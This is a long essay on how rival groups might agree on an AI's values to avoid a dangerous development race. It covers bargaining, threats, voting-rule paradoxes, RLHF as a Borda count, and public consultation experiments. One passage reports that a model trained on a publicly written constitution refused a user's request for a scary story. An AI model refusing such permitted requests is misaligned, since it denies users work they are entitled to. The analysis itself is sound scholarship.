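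People may also fail to make even a small sacrifice. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about 16 trillion dollars, which would yield roughly 800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, which Forethought takes as weak evidence that greater wealth would not make people much more generous. But 50 billion is also about 0.3% of their wealth, so billionaires do quite well by the standard of epsilon-magnanimity. They choose the causes, though, and a winner who did the same might give generously to hospitals and nothing to the people it had just beaten.

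### Groups that a share would not satisfy

Some groups want as much as they can get. Forethought mentions people who might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Others might want more than a rival has. Greater wealth doesn't make such groups easier to satisfy, and they would still have a strong motive to race under an 80/20 split.

Ambitious groups can still compromise if they want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way, and a group that wants to create as much happiness as possible gets every other reachable galaxy. Each gets nearly everything it hoped for. Groups may also share the same resources. If one values pleasure and another values wisdom, they could together create a society whose members have both.

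This can make similar groups harder to reconcile than very different ones. Forethought compares two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, with a third who cares mainly about the environment. Either worshipper can probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Two faiths that each want the whole world to pray to their own god may have more to fight over than the devout and secular groups, even if their members would agree about most other things.

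Intolerance causes a different problem, because a group may mind what its rival does with the rival's own share. Suppose a group values its own influence at *x* but counts each unit of its rival's influence as a loss a quarter as large. Losing an 80/20 contest is then worth 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0, the same as a disaster, so *e* is still 1. An equal split would be worth 0.375 to the group whoever won, which removes the motive to race but is much less than the 1 it would get from complete control. If the group hated its rival's influence more than it valued its own, it would consider an equal split worse than a disaster, and no division could satisfy both groups.

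Some groups object to giving any weight to their rivals' values. The devout group may think it sinful to let unbelievers help decide what is holy, even if the procedure usually went the devout group's way. The secular group may object to giving weight to people who would abolish freedom of conscience. Political systems raise the same difficulty. *How to make the future better* calls for making sure that autocracies don't come to dominate the world after AGI arrives. Someone who agrees might happily include an autocracy's citizens but refuse to include its rulers, who decide whether the country races.

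An inclusive procedure could reassure these groups somewhat by requiring more agreement to impose an outcome than to block one. In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky initially suggested that an AI should need less agreement to rule out a particular future than to steer everyone into one. The devout group could then hope to block an AI that would end its faith, even if the group couldn't make anyone else pray. By the end of the document, he had decided that these rules might not belong in an AI's starting design because they could make its later rules too hard to improve. A group that fears majority rule may care more about such a veto than about having its votes counted. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it values little but a minority values highly.

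Finally, an inclusive procedure would do little about races for profit or security. Brundage says in his comments in *Superintelligence 28* that races can come from competition between companies, military research, or a mixture of the two.

### Threats

A procedure can protect minorities by considering how strongly people feel. Arbital uses the example of animal-rights activists. Once a superintelligence had made everyone rich, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small number of people who strongly objected should be able to stop it. The activists would then not need to control the AI themselves.

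This can also give power to people who want to hurt others. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the problem in Bostrom's method for settling disagreements between moral views. In that method, representatives of each view negotiate, starting from what would happen if one of them, chosen at random, became dictator. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want everybody else to suffer, and this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1, the random choice is worth at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the others. An empty universe, worth 0, would be slightly better. The spiteful 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for leaving the others alone.

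People who aren't spiteful can make threats too. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. If including a group gives it the power to make such threats, others have a new reason to want it excluded from the negotiations, or to build the AI before it can join.

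Forethought argues that even a small risk of groups carrying out their threats could greatly reduce the value of the future, partly because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Scrupulous groups are also at a disadvantage, since they may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

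The obvious remedy, ignoring threats when deciding how much each group gets, requires some way to recognise them. If the devout group says that it will never live peacefully under an AI that permits blasphemy, it may be making a threat or giving an honest warning about how its members will behave. Giving in to such statements would encourage more of them, but ignoring them all would sometimes override people's deepest convictions. Forethought doubts that all groups would accept and maintain a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats. It also says that it has not studied the subject closely and that little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that writing about threats could encourage them.

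### Sharing profits instead

Money is easier to divide than influence over an AI's values. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 race model.

The winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize. Companies may not value the donations as much as keeping the money, so let *d* measure how much they mind, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Winning is then worth (1 − *τ*) + *τ*(1 − *d*), which simplifies to 1 − *τd*. Losing is worth less by (1 − *τ*)*e*, because the companies now compete only for the part that the winner keeps. Dividing this gap by the value of winning gives the new enmity:

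*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If *e* is 0.9, *d* is 0.2 and the winner donates half of the prize, enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.5 (0.9 × 0.5/0.9). When *μ* = 1 and two companies have no information about capabilities, this reduces the chance of disaster from 44% to zero.

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain from such a promise, particularly in the most dangerous races. In their main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 2 would each be willing to pledge everything if *d* is at most 0.4. With enough competitors, companies would sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory, because an unrestrained race would probably leave everyone with nothing. The clause takes effect only if every company signs, to stop any of them from leaving the sacrifice to the others.

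Bova and colleagues' results complicate the case for agreeing early. When everyone knows who leads, the companies can choose a pledge just large enough to make the leader fully safe. If the leader's safety would otherwise be 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough. The prize is then worth 0.75 to the leader, which is better than a 50% chance of keeping all of it. Companies that agree early may have to pledge more than turns out to be necessary. The researchers still advise against waiting, since companies need time to negotiate and long-term safety research may have to start soon. A leader so far ahead that it can already take full precautions also gains nothing by signing late.

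How well a windfall clause works depends on what the rivals are racing for. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the devout group and its rival each have an enmity of 0.9, of which 0.7 comes from fear for their values and 0.2 from money. A windfall clause settles the financial complaint, which leaves an enmity of 0.7 and a 29% chance of disaster in the no-information model. An inclusive procedure settles the complaint about values, which leaves an enmity of 0.2 and no risk. If the rivals are instead two companies, each with an enmity of 0.1 from values and 0.8 from money, a windfall clause removes the risk, while an inclusive procedure leaves it at 38%.

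Money can protect values to some extent. In a market with many AIs, the devout group could spend its payments on schools and its own chatbot. But if the winner had a decisive advantage, the group could buy only what the winner's AI allowed. Someone must also decide where the donations go, and Bova and colleagues note that how companies feel about the donations would depend on how this is done. If the secular group won and chose the causes alone, the money might pay for campaigns against the devout group's faith. Giving both groups a say would help, but the fund would then need its own inclusive procedure.

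## Who is counted and how preferences are combined

Even if the devout group and the secular group agree that the AI will count everyone's preferences, whoever builds it, they still have to write the procedure. As Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, society has no single collective view for an AI to discover. The result depends on who has standing, how the designers measure each person's values, and which social choice rule combines them. A group that loses the argument over any of these could still end up living under its rival's values.

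The groups can't leave these choices to the AI or to a vote, because someone must first decide who gets to vote on them. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Who has standing

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks that excluding children may matter little if their parents have standing, since parents care a great deal about how their children fare. That seems to understate the problem here, because the two groups disagree about what parents may teach their children. Counting children could also change which group wins. Suppose the secular group has 60 adults and 30 children, and the devout group has 40 adults and 60 children. The secular group wins by 60 to 40 if only adults count, but the devout group wins by 100 to 90 if parents cast an extra vote for each child, and both groups could work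 this out before agreeing to anything.

People who don't yet exist could vastly outnumber those who do, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. If they have no standing, the living may use up resources and leave their descendants to deal with the damage. Giving them standing means someone must speak for them, because nobody can ask them what they want. The devout group expects future people to be believers and the secular group expects the opposite, so each would want to appoint the spokesman.

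Animals raise a similar problem. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots that learned their values only from farm managers might treat animals worse than human farmhands do. Robots that also took account of the animals' preferences might treat them better, or might conclude that the farm should let them go. But cows can't state their preferences, so the designers would have to guess them from the cows' behaviour or brain scans. Giving animals standing also settles much of the argument about eating meat before any preferences are combined.

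Digital minds, meaning AIs whose interests might matter morally, are the hardest case because anyone with enough computers could copy them. If each had one vote, they could soon outvote humanity. Baum is uneasy about both excluding and including them. Excluding them just because they would win resembles the way South Africa's white minority excluded the black majority under apartheid, but including them could give them control of the procedure. If rival groups can make copies that share their values, the group with the most computing power gets the most votes, so the rivals would again race for computing power, which the procedure was supposed to stop. The groups could give all digital minds together a fixed share of the influence, but they would then have to bargain over its size.

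### What counts as a person's preference

Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would also drive fast, but one that asked her how people ought to drive would go slower to save energy. One could argue that either method finds what she really wants.

Different methods of measuring people's preferences can give very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, at which a future benefit is worth more than the same benefit today, to infinity, at which it is worth nothing. Some of this spread comes from what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how they asked.

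CEV's designers would still have to decide what kind of further thought the AI should predict. Yudkowsky preferred to imagine people growing wiser together, partly because he thought company would make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to conformity and favour their own members, while individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. He also doubts that more reflection always improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

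A devout man might reach one conclusion after a thousand imagined years of studying scripture and another after a thousand years of debating atheists. The group that designs the imagined scenario could greatly influence what he ends up wanting.

### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the groups have settled all this, and 23 people now decide what a shared AI should say to the young woman whose parents have chosen her a husband. Under policy A, the AI advises her to obey them; under B, to do as she likes; and under C, it sets out both cases without taking a side. The story is invented, but the rankings of the policies come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues.

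| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules give three different results:

- *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.
- *Instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the voters' next choice. A has 8 first places, B has 9 and C has 6, so C goes out. Four of its votes pass to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.
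- *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest, A's win over B. The remaining two results put B first, C second and A last.

People who want the AI to recommend obedience should therefore prefer instant runoff, those who want it to recommend independence should prefer ranked pairs, and those who want it to stay out of the matter should prefer the Borda count. All three groups could sincerely say that they want to count everybody equally. They would be competing over the voting rule instead of the AI, which is still progress, since lobbying for a rule doesn't require anyone to skip safety tests. But a group that expects to lose the argument about the rule may go back to racing.

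To pick a favourable rule, a faction has to know fairly precisely how people will vote. If one of the four voters who rank the options C, A, B changed to C, B, A, then B would win under instant runoff as well as ranked pairs, and would tie with C under the Borda count. This is a reason to settle the rule before anyone has good polls. That is only a partial remedy, because some things are easy to guess without polls. For example, supporters of a compromise that is many people's second choice will like the Borda count whatever the exact figures are.

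Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing an aggregation rule is itself a moral decision, so putting moral questions to a vote only shifts them to that choice, where they are harder to see. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.) They differ less than they suggest from Conitzer and colleagues, who also treat the choice of rule as open and ask whether ordinary democratic norms, such as giving every voter equal weight, should apply to AI at all.

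### What the impossibility theorems rule out

It would help if one rule were clearly better than the rest, so that every faction had to accept it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed why this is hard. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
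- If everybody prefers A to B, the rule puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

The 23 voters show how other rules fail. Comparing options two at a time by majority vote breaks the second condition, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda count breaks the fourth. C wins and A comes last, but if the organisers remove A, B beats C by 13 to 10, although nobody has changed their mind about B or C. Instant runoff has the same weakness, since A wins when all three options are included but C wins if B is removed.

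Fair collective decisions are still possible under Arrow's theorem. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people accept many voting rules that violate it. Relaxing it gives whoever writes the list of options some power over the result, so two rival groups would have to agree on who may add or remove options, as well as on who votes.

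Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a second theorem in the 1970s. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, and there are at least three options that could each win, then someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless the rule is a dictatorship. In the Borda count above, if two of the nine people who rank the options B, C, A pretended to like C least, C would drop to 23 points, A would rise to 22, and B would win with 24. Under instant runoff, if two of the same nine pretended to like C best, B would be eliminated first and C would beat A, an outcome all nine prefer to A winning.

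The theorem does not imply that lying usually helps the voter. A voter who lies without knowing how others will vote may easily get a worse result, and Conitzer and colleagues note that such ignorance can reduce the temptation to lie, though designers can't count on it. A congregation whose members vote as their leaders ask would have an advantage over the same number of people acting alone.

### Exaggeration

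Judges of AI answers often give ratings instead of rankings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The other two could respond by each reporting 9, which would raise the mean to 6. Soon the developers could learn little about the response from any of the ratings.

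The median, or middle rating, prevents this. It is 6 whether the first person reports 3 or 0. As long as people only want the result to be as close as possible to their own rating, none of them can gain by lying.

But the median also gives no extra weight to a minority's strong feelings when they are sincere. If the first person really found the response unbearable, the median would still be 6. A mean would give a passionate minority, such as the animal-rights activists in the previous section, some protection, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

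Some people also have values that they refuse to trade for anything. Baum imagines one person who believes that nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another who believes that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If an AI treats both beliefs as absolute, it has to combine two infinitely strong, conflicting preferences. Designers can cap the strength of any one preference, but this misrepresents what both people believe. The devout group could reasonably object that scoring God's law 10 out of 10 puts it on the same scale as someone's liking for fast cars.

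### What ordinary training does when judges disagree

A company that has never thought about voting rules may already be using one. In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when judges disagree, the reward model ranks answers by how often a randomly chosen judge prefers them to a randomly chosen alternative, which amounts to a Borda count. This is because, when the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted chance of beating the alternatives equals the rate at which it actually beats them, and a higher score always means a higher average chance. The result holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and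 a model that can give each answer any score.

With the 23 voters as judges, such a reward model would favour C, the answer that takes no side, although only six people like it best. The Borda count tends to reward answers that few people strongly dislike. Groups that fear each other's favourite might welcome that, while critics complain that it favours blandness. Many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair of answers to the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. The rule then counts how many pairs an answer wins, and A, B and C would tie with one win each. An engineer could make this change while tidying the data, without realising they were deciding how to treat minorities.

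The last stage of training magnifies a majority more when developers push harder towards high scores. In the standard theory, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to the answer's original probability times exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developers push. Suppose a chatbot is at first equally likely to advise the young woman to obey or to please herself, and six judges in ten prefer the advice to obey. The two scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot recommends obedience 60% of the time if *β* is 1, 88% if *β* is 5, and 98% if *β* is 10.

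The method is also sensitive to near-copies of an answer, which are common because a language model can phrase the same advice in many ways. Suppose the developers add a slightly clumsier version of the advice to please herself, and all ten judges rank it just below the original. The advice to obey gets 12 Borda points from the six judges who favour it. The original advice to please herself gets 6 points from those judges and 8 from the other four, so it wins with 14, even though no judge has changed their mind about obedience. A group that supplied many of the candidate answers could use this effect on purpose.

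A reward model can get even a unanimous judgment wrong. Real reward models can't score each answer separately, because the same internal numbers determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, for some sets of answers and judges, the model that best fits the judgments overall ranks one answer below another that every judge considers worse. The proofs give no estimate of how often this happens.

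### Repairs to the training method

One fix weights each answer by how different it is from the others, so that ten versions of the same advice count for little more than one. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this keeps the scores stable if people judge similar answers in similar ways. That condition fails in the example above, because everyone prefers the smoother version. If the two versions share the weight of a single answer, the gap narrows, but the advice to please herself still comes first. Someone also has to define "similar", and the devout group may see an important difference between two answers that the secular group considers identical.

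Developers can also ask each judge for more than one comparison. With only one, they can't tell a population that hardly cares from one split between two passionate camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per judge are enough to work out what mix of people the judges represent. How long a judge takes to answer may also show how strongly they feel. Developers could then consider how benefits are distributed as well as their total. For example, suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the judges and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the first answer scores higher if developers multiply people's benefits instead of adding them, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

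*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model to give a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, instead of relying on a single score for each answer. For the 23 voters, the model would choose A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, if the developers don't also hold it close to its earlier behaviour. C, the Borda winner, would be the rarest answer. Researchers can also compare methods by dividing the most total benefit that any method could deliver by the total that each one delivers, so a lower ratio is better. When judges reliably pick the answer that suits them, the worst possible ratio for Nash learning is at most about half that for ordinary RLHF.

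This does little for a permanent minority, though. Nash learning varies its answers only when majority preferences form a cycle, as when most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If there are only two answers and six judges in ten prefer the advice to obey, it recommends obedience every time. When the answers do vary, a woman who asks twice may get opposite advice about her marriage, which neither group is likely to consider fair.

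Developers who want to preserve disagreement can instead train several reward models, each for a different part of the population. The chatbot can then show more than one answer, look for common ground, or choose answers at random in proportion to their support. It can also adapt to each user, though this may narrow the range of views people hear. The evidence for these methods is mostly mathematical results about idealised training, which show what a developer could promise a rival group but not whether the promise would reassure them.

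### Changing the voters

A group that can't change the rule for combining preferences may still be able to change who votes or what they believe. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to do this. Designers might give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or divide people into districts that favour one side. Outsiders might hack the system. A biased count could also serve as publicity. Authoritarian governments hold elections they can't lose to look legitimate, and a company could likewise present its own opinions as the voice of humanity.

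In one of Baum's examples of an AI race, one country spends its money on AI and another spends it on weapons. The first country wins and builds an AI that follows the values of every living person. The second country then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows only the survivors' values. Including everyone's values would have reduced the second country's motive to win the race, but it would also have given that country a motive to attack the first.

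Baum admits that states may be reluctant to commit mass murder for this purpose, and a country that already had a say in the AI would have less to gain. But he thinks an extremely powerful AI might tempt them, and that they could badly misjudge the risks, as governments did when they planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter. The groups could guard against such killings by recording everyone's preferences on an agreed date and still counting them after people die. That would remove this reason to kill people later, but it would leave out anyone born after the date and do nothing about earlier killings. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, today's population would probably give more weight to nature and future generations, so an AI that counts only the living rewards past conquest.

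A government can also use gentler, slower methods to change whose preferences are counted. It can encourage births in one community and suppress them in another, or discourage its opponents from taking part. If digital minds have standing, it can copy the ones that agree with it.

A group can also change people's values before the count. Some ways of doing this are clearly wrong, such as forcing a people to give up its culture. Others are normal in a free society, where parents, teachers, preachers and philosophers all try to change what people value, and Baum would be sorry to see them stop. Cases in between are harder to judge. For example, the secular group may regard religious schools as indoctrination, and the devout group may say the same of state schools. Baum points out that a count of people's values can't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable, because the influence affects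 the count. The groups would have to agree on a separate standard first. Otherwise, a group that gave up racing to build the AI might race to persuade the public instead, perhaps with its own popular chatbot.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to add up

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the whole exercise. They start with the best theoretical argument for it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences fit a numerical scale, called a utility function, in the way that standard decision theory requires, and that the AI's do too. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI must in effect maximise a weighted sum,

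*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight that it receives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the first assumption. A person may be unable to say whether a career or a family matters more, yet not regard the two as equal. Comparing different people's preferences is even harder. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and somebody must justify them before the AI can balance the young woman's wish for freedom against her parents' wish for obedience.

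Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the preferences people report often aren't the ones that matter. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but their enjoyment is poor evidence that the chatbot should do it. Similarly, if most judges don't notice certain insults to a minority, a majority vote will teach the AI that the insults are harmless. For such questions, they would consider giving some people a veto, or giving more weight to people the AI's answers could hurt. These are still ways of combining judgments, so this part of their criticism applies mainly to crude counting.

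Their political objection goes further. They think no developer with a realistic chance of building an AI that impartially serves all of humanity has an incentive to do so, because companies need investors and must obey their governments. They think an attempt to serve everyone through one powerful system is more likely to end in a "tyranny of creator values". If they are right, nobody may ever build an AI based on the agreement that the two groups have just been negotiating. That conclusion seems too strong, because in the race models even a leader had a selfish reason to share when its lead was modest, although nobody has shown that real companies see their position this way.

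Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate rules for each job AI does. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. It should respect the user's values, admit when a choice has no clear answer, and refuse to help hurt others. The devout group and the secular group might agree on a fair amount of this without agreeing about God. For instance, both could accept that an assistant must not lie to the young woman or secretly report her questions to her parents.

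But negotiation doesn't remove the earlier problems. Someone still has to decide who takes part, and if everybody must agree, a single group can hold out for better terms. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what they would have agreed to. This takes much less effort than actual negotiation, but the groups would have to trust whoever predicted the agreement, much as they would with CEV.

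The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite for a similar argument, also looks for principles that people can accept while still disagreeing about morality. Rawls, who devised the veil of ignorance, called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. Human rights are the usual example, because people support them for different reasons. One person thinks God made human life sacred, another thinks governments owe these rights to their citizens, and a third supports them because they seem to prevent a lot of suffering.

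Such principles are seldom both widely accepted and specific enough to guide an AI. Nearly everyone favours fairness, but people disagree about whether it requires equal treatment or equal results. Prohibitions on violence have broad support, but they don't settle most of what a chatbot should say. The two groups might agree that an AI must never help anyone force the young woman to marry, but disagree about what it should tell her when she asks whether she ought to marry.

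## What happened when developers asked the public

An AI that counts everyone's preferences can calm rivals only if people accept its behaviour when they don't get their way. Since 2023, several AI companies have asked the public how their systems should behave, and researchers have tested whether software can help people who disagree write a joint statement. The participants were ordinary citizens, few of whom could have started a race to build AI, but their answers suggest what opposed groups can agree on. The companies' conduct afterwards shows how much influence the public had.

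### The public writes a constitution

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project made the best-documented attempt to consult the public in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as that the AI should report crimes. That left 275 statements.

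Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. An ordinary vote count would have let the larger group decide almost everything. Huang and colleagues instead scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with it:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement needed about 85% support in each group if both groups liked it equally, or 72% support in one group if everyone in the other liked it. After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles.

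*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection seems unfair when applied to the smaller of the two groups, which could block any statement that more than 28% of its members did not support. But it is right about minorities too small to form their own group. Suppose 50 devout people are the only ones in a sample of 1,000 to reject a statement, and the software puts them in a group of 350. The statement has the support of everyone in the larger group and 86% of the smaller one, so it passes easily with a score of 0.86, although every devout person voted against it.

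Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model with the public's constitution gave less stereotyped answers in all nine areas of a standard test for social bias. It also explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to give a view. On survey questions about politics, however, its answers matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because it refused to answer more often. An AI that states facts and stays out of politics might satisfy rivals who mainly fear each other's propaganda, but the devout group would still have no AI that taught its faith.

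### Principles and cases

Most of the 75 principles are uncontroversial, such as that the chatbot should be truthful and treat people with respect. Participants disagreed on statements that required choosing between two things many people value. Two such statements were that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the researchers left them out.

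Leaving them out did not settle the question, because under the public's constitution the model should prefer both the answer that most respects human autonomy and the answer that best helps communities flourish together. The young woman who doesn't want to marry could appeal to the first principle, and her parents to the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Popular principles can also have effects their supporters may not have wanted. The public's constitution favours the least scary response, and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story to a user who asked for one.

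OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgments on specific cases with the company's own rules. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

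The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also says that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so the model may have read them in a way people would like. Most importantly, the figure measures people's agreement with OpenAI's rules, not with each other. OpenAI concedes that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

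Opposed groups may find it easier to agree on how an AI should handle a dispute than on who is right. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. The process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70% consensus across the political groups, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*. Such a standard could help the American officials who want to buy unbiased models but have struggled to define them. People would still disagree about issues such as abortion, even if they agreed that a chatbot had described the debate fairly.

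Comparisons between countries suggest something similar. Meta has run forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. As Meta describes them, participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. A forum in October 2023 included 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and one a year later included 887 from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in consulting 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI, and were more willing to let an agent act for them if they could approve the final step. In both countries, they preferred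 agents adapted to their culture over standard ones.

In two related forums on AI glasses and other wearable devices, Indians and Americans both strongly supported giving users control over their data but differed over oversight by governments and other institutions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. One likely reason is that people can choose their own privacy settings, while a government's rule applies even to those who dislike it. The rules at stake in a race to build one dominant AI would also apply to people who dislike them.

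The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach many more countries. The project's annual review counts over 10,000 participants in six rounds during 2025, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts more than 6,000 in seven. The review reports that people across cultures strongly favor transparency and some way to challenge an AI's decisions, but that views on other issues differ by region and culture.

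Some of these results need careful interpretation. In 2025, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. In a later round, with 1,103 people from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement. The wording differed slightly, and the Collective Intelligence Project warns that the later round was not a nationally representative poll, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Still, a group that wanted AI to have more power could cite the first figure while its opponents cited the second.

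### Whether the losers accepted the result

Huang and colleagues draw on Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still be happy with the outcome of a fair procedure. Since the votes on most statements were not very polarised, they expect fewer groups to reject the constitution. That is a reasonable guess, but they report no vote on the finished document. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals either, and admits it may have misunderstood what they wanted. Huang and colleagues also gave every principle the same weight, even though people probably care about some far more than others. For example, someone who would race to stop an AI from undermining her religion cares much more about that than about whether the AI is concise.

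The best evidence on acceptance comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people with different opinions find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free public discussion should work. One language model drafts possible group statements from the participants' written opinions, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse each draft. The participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

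In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in April and May 2023, participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements.

Two other results matter more to a group that expects to lose. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups were less divided after the process. It also reports that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after participants' criticism gave the minority more than its share. This might well reassure a minority, but if the devout group were the majority, it might ask why its views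 got less weight than its numbers warranted.

Endorsing a statement is also much easier than living under a rule. A secular man might sign a paragraph that acknowledges the value of religious education, then object strongly when a school's AI acts on it. Political theorists also worry that agreement can become an end in itself. A statement that offends nobody may simply avoid the point in dispute, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses an argument by Volpe (2025) that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

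Some people may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study of how learning about AI's role affects people's willingness to take part, and warns that acceptance can be much lower in some groups. If those are the groups that most distrust AI, the procedure would lose the people who most need reassurance.

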